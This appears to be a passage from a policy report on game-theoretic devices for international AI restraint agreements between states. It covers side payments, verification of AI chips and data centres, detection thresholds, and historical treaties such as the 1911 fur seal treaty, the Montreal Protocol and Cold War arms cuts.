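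Their proof shows that players could reach such an outcome, but they might not, for instance because they quarrel over how to divide the gain. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as equal shares, when players can't agree. They also point out that anyone can stop after the first small promises, so the process can't leave players far from where they started. Governments could apply the idea by exchanging a batch of chips for a month of verified restraint, then deciding whether to continue.

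### Sharing discoveries with the state that is behind

Stafford and Trager propose that the leader in AI give its rival knowledge as a side payment. In their model, a leader and a laggard can each do research in every period. Research costs money, sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. At a point nobody knows in advance, one discovery produces "transformative AI", which brings lasting gains to the state that gets there first and lasting losses to the other.

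Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to competing permanently. The leader gains because it is sure to finish first and because the laggard no longer causes accidents. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research.

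The pact differs from joint restraint because the leader keeps developing AI. It can reduce the pressure to rush and the number of accidents during development, but it offers no protection if transformative AI is itself the main danger. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies. The laggard also has to accept that it will lose the race. If Katzke and Futerman are right that being at the mercy of a rival's superintelligence is as bad as extinction, no amount of shared technology would compensate the laggard for losing.

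#### Neither too close nor too far behind

When the benefits of ordinary AI advances are moderate and the stakes of finishing first are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough to share. Both prefer the pact only when the laggard is two discoveries behind.

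Lowering the stakes can make agreement harder. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad in this example, the pact fails at every gap between the two sides. The laggard would now accept it even when one discovery behind, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to give anything away. If ordinary AI advances are valuable enough, no deal is possible at any gap, because both sides want to keep doing research for its immediate benefits.

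Nobody can measure the gap between the United States and China in these units, so we can't tell from the model whether they are in the right range. But the model suggests that the opportunity for such a pact could disappear if the gap either narrowed or widened.

#### Why money can fail where knowledge works

A single cash payment can fail because the laggard can take the money and resume its research. Regular payments can also fail. While the laggard is idle, the leader moves further ahead and has less to fear from a race, so it is willing to pay less and less. The laggard can see that the payments will stop once it is too far behind to compete, so it will resume research before then. The leader foresees this and stops paying sooner, which gives the laggard a reason to resume even earlier. In some cases, the same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the two never make a deal.

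Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep to the agreement. Sharing has the clearest advantage over cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. If discoveries are rare, regular payments can last long enough to be worthwhile. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only a cash agreement works.

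#### Can the pact survive cheating that nobody sees?

Stafford and Trager claim that their pact can hold even when states can't verify compliance. They support this with two variations on their model. In one, the laggard can do research in secret. It may still prefer to comply, because research is expensive, an accident would reveal the secret work, and it receives the leader's discoveries anyway. The pact holds best if transformative AI is far away or accidents are likely or severe. In other cases, the laggard gains more from secret research, and the leader refuses to share from the beginning.

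In the other variation, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. Sometimes a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to give. The laggard can't tell this apart from cheating, so the pact collapses.

These results are narrower than the claim. In each variation, only one side can hide its conduct, and the pact survives only under some conditions. Stafford and Trager say that some ability to detect large-scale cheating will often be necessary in practice.

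*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that choose how fast to develop new capabilities while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the most capable system gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. When this risk is high enough, the firms can slow down out of self-interest, without any payment. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and slowing down can both be equilibria. But if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, one can build up a larger lead before its rival responds, so mutual restraint is harder to sustain.

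In Stafford and Trager's model, a cheater who researches in secret starts behind and has to overtake the leader, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm can cheat from a tie and pull ahead. The closer the United States and China are in AI development, the less a pact that tolerates secret research should reassure them.

### Chips, shared benefits and safety research

A leader can offer access to its technology without revealing how it works. Stafford and Trager mention access through an online interface. The leader could also share income or medical advances from AI, or relax its limits on advanced chip sales.

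These inducements differ in how easily the leader can take them back. Suppose a state gets computing power worth 2 to it, but loses it as soon as it races. By the formula for rewards, its trust threshold falls from 87.5% to 62.5%. If it instead receives the same computing power in advance and keeps it whatever it does, all its payoffs rise by 2 and the threshold doesn't change. Chips can do harm if they are more useful for racing than for anything else. A gift that raises the state's payoff for racing alone from 8 to 10, but leaves its other payoffs unchanged, gives it the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma.

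From the leader's point of view, renting out computing power is therefore a better inducement than selling chips. The recipient will find renting less attractive, because it would depend on a rival that could cut off its access at any time. Chips in jointly monitored data centres, as in the plan by Scher and colleagues, might be a compromise. The recipient would have the chips on its own soil, and the leader would get some warning of any attempt to misuse them.

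Side payments can strengthen a rival, as the record of nuclear assistance shows. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states receiving such help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them. But one of the studies they cite also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme, and the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. The help may therefore have increased the ability to build weapons while its conditions reduced the number of states that tried. AI could be a harder case if the same chips and methods serve both civilian systems and the most dangerous ones.

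A leader might offer safety research as a side payment because it makes a rival's systems less dangerous without necessarily making them more powerful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a scenario in which an agreement commits the state that is behind to the leader's safety research. Such research works as an inducement only if the leader is willing to withhold it from a state that cheats, yet a leader that fears an accident in its rival's laboratories has the most reason to share it when the rival is racing. The rival could therefore expect to get the research whether or not it complies. Safer racing could also make racing more tempting, as in the earlier model, where a lower risk of disaster turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

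### Promises to pay and threats to race

A state that gives up racing in return for later benefits has to trust the payer. If the leader promises a share of the wealth from advanced AI, it will owe the most after it has won, when it least needs the other side's cooperation. Its legislature might also refuse to fund the payment after an election. The leader could make its promise more believable by giving its rival part-ownership of the data centres that run the new systems, or by paying in small instalments as the rival complies. Instalments limit what either side can lose by trusting the other, but they can't secure a payment due only after the race ends.

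Payments can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In Stafford and Trager's example, a laggard three discoveries behind the leader gets nothing, but one that is two behind gets a share of everything the leader learns. A state that expected such an offer would have a reason to speed up before it was made. The model leaves out this effect because it takes the initial gap as given. Divide-and-conquer offers create a similar incentive, because a government that seems indifferent to the danger can hope for a larger payment.

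A payer can reduce this problem by announcing the same fixed terms for every state that joins, however threatening it looks. This would be expensive: in the five-state example, equal payments cost 35 instead of 16. The payer could also base eligibility on what states were doing before the announcement, so that a state would gain nothing by starting a new project. Insurance rewards threats less than either approach, because it pays a state only if that state holds back and another does not, and pays nothing for having been willing to race.

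## What if compliance is hard to observe?

Insurance can pay the right state only if someone can tell who restrained and who raced, and most of the other devices have the same weakness. Verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, helps even two states that would never cheat on a restrained partner, because each still fears restraining alone. If a check exposes a racing rival, the other state can start racing again before it has lost much, so it needs less trust to agree to restraint.

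### How detection lowers the trust threshold

Suppose that two states in the standard example agree to restrain, and that each has a probability q of catching the other in time if it races. "In time" means soon enough to race too, so that both end up with the 7 that a joint race brings. A state that restrains alone then gets 7q on average instead of 0. A state that races alone gets 8 if it escapes notice and 7 if it doesn't, an average of 8 − q. With these payoffs, the trust threshold becomes

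p* = 7(1−q) / (8−6q).

| Chance of catching a racer in time | Trust threshold in the standard example | Trust threshold if a lone racer gets 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | none |
| 25% | 81% | none |
| 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 75% | 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 27% | 29% |
| 99% | 3% | 3% |

Detection helps mostly by protecting the state that shows restraint. If a 90% chance of detection only reduced the racing state's gain and left the other state with 0, the threshold would still be 79%. If it only protected the other state, the threshold would be 41%.

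The game in the last column starts as a prisoner's dilemma. Once the chance of detection exceeds one third, a state that races expects less than the 9 it would get from joint restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt. At 50%, the two states need as much trust as in the standard example without verification.

Late detection helps much less than timely detection. If a state has a 90% chance of catching its rival, but so late that it ends up with 3 and the rival keeps its 8, the threshold is 81%. A 50% chance of catching the rival in time would be better.

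False alarms also weaken agreements. If there is a 20% chance that a mistaken accusation sets off a race between two honest states, joint restraint is worth 8.6 on average instead of 9. With a 90% chance of detection, the threshold then rises from 27% to 32%. This change is small, but the risk grows with repeated checks. Monthly checks, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, would end more than a fifth of honest agreements within a year if every alarm led to a race. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. More intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the suspect computers and partial penalties could follow.

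### Which devices depend on observation

Of the four mechanisms, communication depends least on being able to observe compliance. In a stag hunt, a state that expects its rival to keep a promise wants to keep its own, even if no one can check. Shared evidence of danger also remains effective, because a government that thinks racing alone would harm it has a reason not to race even in secret.

Reputation suffers more. In the earlier example, where opportunists broke 70% of their small promises, one kept promise raised trust from 60% to 83%. If half the breaches went unnoticed, one apparently kept promise would raise it only to 70%.

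A first move can't influence a follower that doesn't see it. Conditional commitments have a less obvious weakness, because everyone can see who signed but not what the signatories do next. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a penalty just above 1 deters cheating if every breach is detected. The penalty must exceed 2 if half of breaches are detected, and 10 if only one in ten is. Side payments also become less effective when breaches are hard to prove. A lone racer's promise to pay its victim 4 lowers the threshold to 37.5% if the victim can always prove its case, but only to 62.5% if it can do so half the time. The pact in which the leader shares discoveries is a partial exception, since it can sometimes survive secret research by the laggard.

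In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, companies would stop advancing if and only if their rivals stopped. If they can't monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first.

### Why states refuse inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors who can detect cheating may also learn other military secrets. They consider fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation for why states seldom limit their arms, because a state that means to comply could let the other side inspect.

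In their model, one state may arm and another watches it. The watcher can rely on its own spies and satellites, or the two can agree on inspections. For an agreement to hold, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watcher would rather use what it learns to attack or arm than keep the agreement. If inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, the states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

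The standard example shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose the states need a 75% chance of detection, and the inspections that achieve it expose secrets that would help the inspecting state in a race. If the secrets raise that state's payoff from a race from 7 to 8.5, it still prefers the 9 it gets from joint restraint, but if they raise it to 10, it would break the agreement. The other state can foresee this and keeps the inspectors out.

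Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three historical periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took this obstruction as evidence that he was still hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

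Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military production, so each side would have needed inspectors in the other's country. Britain refused to allow inspections, partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

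During the Cold War, talks on a nuclear freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had made missiles easier to count. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The treaty that later banned these missiles provided for narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

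The missile talks are the most persuasive of these cases because the same two rivals reached an agreement over the same weapons after redesigning the inspections. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so the inspection procedures weren't the only change. The argument about Iraq is weaker. Coe and Vaynman claim that without the threat to his security, Saddam would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. But he planned to restart the weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have made that harder.

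The arms races in these periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how much was at stake, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the problem caused.

AI could be harder to monitor than any of these weapons because its military and civilian uses are so similar. Inspectors would see economic secrets as well as military ones, according to the introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

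An independent monitor that reported only whether each state was complying could reduce the problem. But both governments would have to trust it, and the experience in Iraq shows that a rival's spies might infiltrate it. Coe and Vaynman also expect agreements to be easier for open societies, because outsiders can already see much of what they do. In the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage and pressed for inspections that the Soviet Union resisted. The United States and China may well divide over inspections in the same way.

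### What could inspectors check for AI?

Early proposals borrowed heavily from arms control. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) included inspections, satellites, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and a register of chip locations, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Later proposals added devices that would record what AI chips do.

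Baker and colleagues start with the ways a state could cheat. It could lie about how it had used chips the other side knew about, report a forbidden activity truthfully and hope nobody noticed the violation, do undeclared work in a known data centre, or build a secret one. A rational cheat picks the easiest route, so q depends on the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheats on three routes and only 50% on the fourth, q is about 50%. Using several methods helps if they cover the weakest route. For example, three independent methods that each catch half of the cheats on that route would together catch 87.5%.

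| What inspectors check | Main methods | How ready they are |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Tracking from factory to data centre, factory inspections | Feasible now, in the judgement of Koopmanschap and Barten, because few companies can make advanced chips |
| Hidden data centres | Satellites, electricity and sales records, whistleblowers, intelligence | Good for large sites that nobody has tried to conceal, poor for small ones |
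| Large training runs in known data centres | Records signed by the chips, network taps, power meters, repeating samples of the work | Partly developed; cheats could probably evade them without much more research |
| Deployment from known data centres | The same methods, plus tests of the model on trusted chips | One small pilot of confidential tests; most methods would miss small-scale use |

The assessments of training and deployment are by Baker and colleagues and date from July 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

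Security features inside AI chips could give the clearest view of training and deployment, because the chips would keep signed records of the code and data they used. But a state would have to trust hardware that its rival might have designed or tampered with. Existing features have a poor record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. Some flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

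Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides could examine a simple design before installing it. Network taps would copy samples of the data passing between chips, and power meters would show whether the chips were working harder than the declared task required. Inspectors could also repeat random parts of a training run to see whether they got the same result. The strongest taps would require changes to the hardware around the chips, and precise monitoring could take millions of devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record the traffic in and out of a cluster, but it doesn't deal with undeclared chips.

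Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start soonest. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. But a government could reduce the risk of a leak by using a small, carefully vetted team, especially if AI did more of the engineering.

At known data centres, good design could keep the conflict between transparency and secrecy fairly mild. Baker and colleagues describe a jointly guarded group of computers that would run the checks. The inspecting side would make sure nobody tampered with the machines, while the inspected side would control what information left the building. The only output might be a pass or fail verdict. This resembles the missile factory's sensor. A search for hidden data centres would be harder to reconcile with secrecy, because it might take inspectors into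 military bases that contain no AI chips but many other secrets.

### Hidden data centres

Large data centres are difficult to disguise. A data centre of about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, needs distinctive cooling equipment that satellites can see. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

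Researchers have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Other records could probably account for much of the remainder, but perhaps a million chips would still be missing. Deliberate concealment makes chips harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

These gaps matter most for a strict agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, but satellites could reliably find only sites at least about 600 times that size. If each chip performed 4×10^14 useful calculations per second, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could reach the draft's training limit in about a month.

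Tracking new chips would prevent hidden sites from expanding, so inspectors would have to find only the chips that a state had hidden before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking realistic because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and another, ASML, makes the most advanced machines needed to produce them. They assess technical feasibility but not political resistance or how each side would check the other's enforcement.

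### Detection gets harder over time

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to build a system of a given ability. Suppose the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Satellites might no longer find it by then. If q fell from 90% to 50% as a result, the trust threshold would rise from 27% to 70%. Two governments that each saw a 60% chance that the other would show restraint would then return to racing, even though neither had changed its aims.

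Distributed computing also makes compliance harder to observe. A developer could divide 10,000 chips among 100 containers in different places and train one model across all of them, which would be hard to detect from satellite images or electricity records. Whistleblowers and records of chip ownership could still expose the project, because somebody would have to obtain the chips and run the sites. Consumer chips would be harder to track, because the main tracking proposals cover only specialised chips.

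Measurement errors also matter more as the industry grows. If power meters can't account for 5% of the work done by a million chips, a state could hide the work of 50,000 chips.

Baker and colleagues doubt that governments could enforce a fixed limit on computing power or capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will eventually spread. Governments could buy more time by restricting chip production or large experiments on new algorithms. But these restrictions would give inspectors more to check, and experiments that used few chips would be easy to hide.

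### Can information make a race worse?

Verification produces information, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) argue that more information can make a race more dangerous. They use a model in which teams choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also studied the effect of information, and Abraham and colleagues cite their work among studies of how to promote cooperation in a race.

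A simple example shows why the effect can go either way. Suppose that cutting corners on safety is worth 9 to a state in a close race, where it could decide the winner, and nothing when one side is far ahead. In both cases it adds 4 in expected damage. If the states know only that there is a one-in-three chance of a close race, cutting corners brings an average gain of 3, which is less than the damage, so neither does it. If they learn that the race is close, both cut corners. But if the chance of a close race is one in two, the average gain is 4.5, and both cut corners unless they learn that one of them is far ahead.

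Certainty about the technology itself can also encourage racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which states are more likely to race when they are sure they can build superintelligence and not very worried about a catastrophe. Such certainty makes the laggard desperate and the leader overconfident. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause more feasible because neither side can be sure that racing would succeed.

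In the laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players' unsafe choices depended more on who was ahead than on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. A precise ranking of the two countries could therefore provoke whichever was behind. However, Sarah Kreps's warning about a long period of uncertainty is a reason to share more information, because a government that can't see its rival's progress may imagine that the rival is about to win.

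These arguments concern how capable a rival's systems are, whereas verification is supposed to reveal whether the rival is complying with the agreed limits. Evidence of compliance makes restraint less risky, but evidence of capability may show a state that it could win, or that it is about to lose. Inspectors can't always check compliance without also learning about capability. For example, an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre to check a limit also learns how quickly the rival could resume the race.

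Governments could reduce this problem by releasing only a verdict on whether each side had complied. How much the verdict revealed would depend on what the agreement limited. If it capped scores on a test of dangerous abilities, a pass would show that the rival's systems were still below that level. A verdict on a computing power cap would reveal less about the systems' abilities, but the cap would become a poorer guide to danger as algorithms improved.

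## Which devices did earlier international agreements use?

Earlier agreements relied mainly on side payments, trade restrictions and first moves. Payments and trade restrictions could bring in states that would otherwise have done better by staying out. First moves worked mostly where the state that moved first had little use for what it gave up, so they are weaker evidence about AI than they appear.

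### The fur seal treaty of 1911

Fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific but spend much of their lives in the open sea. In the late nineteenth century, the United States and Russia could control hunting on their own islands but not on the high seas, where Canadian and Japanese crews killed the seals. Hunting at sea was wasteful, partly because many of the dead seals sank. According to *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the seals had nearly died out by about 1900.

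The four countries together would have gained from hunting only on land, but most of the gain would have gone to those with breeding islands. Canada had none, so a simple ban on hunting at sea would have left its sealers with nothing.

The United States tried other remedies before it paid anyone. It arrested Canadian sealers, then took its dispute with Britain, which conducted Canada's foreign relations, to arbitration in 1893. The arbitration failed to save the seals, according to *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* (2024). In November 1897, the United States, Japan and Russia signed a ban on hunting seals at sea that would take effect only if Britain joined. Britain disapproved of the ban, according to *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*, so it never took effect. The next month, the United States forbade its own citizens to hunt seals at sea north of the 35th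 parallel, according to *North Pacific Sealing Convention*. Foreign sealers had no reason to stop hunting too, since they now had fewer competitors.

The conditional commitment and the first move both failed because neither gave Canada anything in return for stopping. The treaty of July 1911 compensated Canada and Japan with 15% each of the skins that the United States and Russia took on their own islands.

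Suppose the island harvest is worth 100 a year if Canada and Japan don't hunt at sea and 50 if they do, and that hunting at sea earns them 10 each. If each country gets 15% of the larger harvest for stopping, it receives 15, and the island owners keep 70 instead of 50. Everyone gains, provided that a country loses its share if it resumes hunting at sea.

The payments came out of the harvest, so they would grow with the herd. They could also stop. If the herd had fewer than 100,000 seals, a separate 1911 treaty let the owner suspend nearly all killing without handing over skins or money (published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO, 1911). The recipients therefore had a stake in the herd's recovery.

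Payments alone would not have kept a fifth country out of the hunt. *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911) required the members to patrol the area and punish violations. According to the text in NOAA's *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911), they also closed their ports to ships hunting at sea and agreed to keep out illegal skins. An outsider would therefore have struggled to find supplies or buyers. Barrett, in *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, credits the treaty's success to the combination of banning hunting at sea, sharing the harvest, enforcing both participation and compliance, and deterring newcomers.

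The herd grew from roughly 200,000 to well over a million in about thirty years, and the treaty lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941.

It also helped that only four countries had to agree, and that the herd was so small by 1911 that crews at sea gave up little by stopping, so compensating them cost little. The US government earned substantial royalties from sealskins, as NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* notes, so it had a direct interest in paying. Still, Britain had rejected a similar ban without payments in 1897, which is fairly good evidence that the payments mattered. The comparison isn't clean, because another fourteen years of hunting had made going without an agreement worse for everyone.

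### The Montreal Protocol of 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that such chemicals do the same damage wherever anyone releases them. A country that stops using them pays the whole cost of stopping but gets only part of the benefit, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

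Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in September 1987. It could take effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it, and it took effect in January 1989. Members agreed to ban trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. In 1990, they added a fund to help developing countries comply. The fund started with $160 million for three years and could grow by another $80 million if countries such as China and India joined the protocol.

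Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when members use trade restrictions to penalise outsiders, a country prefers to join if enough others have joined, much as in a coordination game. Cutting emissions is still a prisoner's dilemma, but membership now requires those cuts.

Suppose joining costs a country 6 more than it gains from its own cuts, and a country outside loses 0.1 in trade for each member. A country would stay out of an agreement with 40 members, because it loses only 4 by doing so, but it would join one with 80 members, because staying out would lose it 8. An agreement tends to lose members if it starts below the tipping point of 60 and to grow if it starts above it. The ratification threshold helped because the treaty's duties began only once countries making up much of the market had joined. By the late 1990s, 163 countries had ratified.

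Barrett argues that when members have to enforce an agreement themselves, payments alone hardly change how much cooperation they can sustain. In his account, the fund shifted the difficulty from making rich countries cut their own emissions to making them pay for cuts elsewhere. *Who will win the ozone game* argues that developing countries could have bargained for larger payments, and that the ten extra years they received to comply made the agreement less stable.

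#### Did cheap substitutes do the work?

The treaty may have succeeded because replacing CFCs turned out to be cheap. If a country saves more by preventing skin cancers at home than it spends on substitutes, it will stop using CFCs whatever others do, and no device is needed to persuade it. FAO gives a theoretical reason to suspect this. Cooperation among very many countries lasts only if it achieves little more than they would achieve without it.

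This probably explains much of what the rich countries did. The United States, for example, had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, long before the treaty. But it doesn't explain why China and India stayed out until there was a fund. Low costs made agreement easier, but the agreement also helped to lower those costs, because the prospect of limits gave companies a reason to develop substitutes. In March 1988, six months after governments had signed, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

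The treaty is widely credited with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Barrett told the same outlet that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute", which he thinks the Paris agreement fails to provide.

Even so, Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that governments can simply copy the trade restrictions into a climate treaty, where strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members have to be willing to carry out the penalty, and refusing to trade in everything made with fossil fuels costs far more than refusing to trade in one group of chemicals.

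### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Both superpowers had advanced programmes by then, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009).

The United States gave up its biological weapons unilaterally, but they had limited military value to it. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, describe an internal review before the decision, in which Nixon's science advisers reported that biological weapons were slow, unpredictable and unreliable in the field. The United States also had nuclear weapons for retaliation, and it kept its chemical weapons, which officials valued more.

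A state that has other ways to defend itself can more safely restrain first. In the standard example, a state that restrains alone gets 0, and it can accept at most a 22% chance that its rival is an opportunist. If its other defenses raise that payoff to 6.5, the limit rises to 80%. If restraining alone is worth more than a joint race, the state should give up the weapon whatever it thinks of its rival.

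Nixon had other motives too. His government faced criticism at home and abroad for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and it worried that poorer countries would acquire biological weapons. Secret American trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a huge scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* argues that Nixon wanted to discourage other countries from acquiring them by persuading those countries, misleadingly, that the weapons had little military use.

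After the announcement, the United States took steps that others could observe. In July 1971 it began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities, and it later invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union stopped insisting on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1971, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, nearly two and a half years after Nixon's speech.

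It is hard to say how much the American example contributed. Bidgood and Revill think it built momentum, but both governments also wanted to clear the way for talks on nuclear weapons, which mattered more to them. In their hurry, they weakened the original British draft, and the convention had no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russia did not admit the programme existed until 1992. Soviet leaders may have seen a chance to race alone, or they may have distrusted the United States. A Russian expert later told Western scholars that the Soviet military would not have believed any evidence that the United States had stopped its own programme. Either motive would have led to the same hidden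 laboratories. Visits to converted sites could not prove that a programme had ended, because there might have been other sites.

### The test moratorium of 1985 and the nuclear cuts of 1991–92

In July 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He extended the halt several times. The Soviet Union carried out no nuclear tests for about 19 months, while the United States carried out more than 20. The halt ended after an American test in February 1987.

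Many of Ronald Reagan's officials distrusted Gorbachev's halt to testing because Nikita Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. They also doubted that the halt was much of a sacrifice for Moscow, since some believed that the Soviet Union had just completed an unusually large round of tests. Gorbachev had written to Reagan only a day before he told the public, which made the offer look like propaganda.

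A better signal might have made no difference. The United States was building new nuclear weapons and developing a missile defence system, and Reagan concluded in December 1985 that the country would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. It apparently preferred to test regardless of what the Soviet Union did, so on this question it wasn't an assurance type that a first move could reassure.

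Reagan responded to the offer by inviting Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada. The two sides measured each other's tests in 1988, and two older treaties limiting the size of nuclear explosions came into force in 1990. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive these talks, and they cite scholars who believe Gorbachev's persistence gradually reduced some Western distrust.

#### Matching cuts without a treaty

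Six years later, the United States moved first and the Soviet Union replied within days. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. An American diplomat had briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush had telephoned him before going on television.

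Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar cuts and promised to take 503 long-range missiles off alert. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further measures in January 1992. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes these as "reciprocal unilateral commitments", which were politically but not legally binding and could not be verified.

Neither government had much to gain by cheating. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and Bush worried mainly about who controlled the Soviet weapons. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, by Sokov and Potter, reports that Moscow had a similar fear about its tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Both governments also needed to save money. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles.

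Each side might therefore have made some of the cuts anyway. But many senior Soviet officials at first doubted that Bush's offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's government needed some persuading. This suggests that the American announcement led the Soviet government to do more than publish plans it already had.

Because there was no treaty, the cuts were fast but incomplete. Moscow did not accept everything Bush proposed, and no treaty has limited either side's short-range nuclear forces as a whole. Yet Gorbachev's reply included a new one-year halt to nuclear tests, which helped prompt an October 1992 law suspending US testing. The United States has kept to that suspension since, according to Bidgood and Revill. So an offer much like the one that failed in 1985 succeeded in 1991, after the American build-up had largely finished and relations had improved. Bidgood and Revill can't tell whether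 Bush's personal approach, the friendlier relationship or the size of his cuts best explains why Moscow took him seriously.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What a state could gain by refusing restraint | Devices in order of use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals | Income from hunting at sea | Conditional ban and American first move, both in 1897; then shared skins, closed ports and patrols | Hunting at sea largely stopped and the herd recovered |
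| Ozone layer | Savings from using CFCs | Ratification threshold, trade restrictions, then a fund | 163 ratifications within about ten years |
| Biological weapons | Little for the United States; a secret arsenal for the Soviet Union | American first move, visible destruction of stocks, then a treaty | A ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| Nuclear cuts, 1991–92 | Little for either side | Private talks, American first move, matching announcements | Fast cuts without legal limits |
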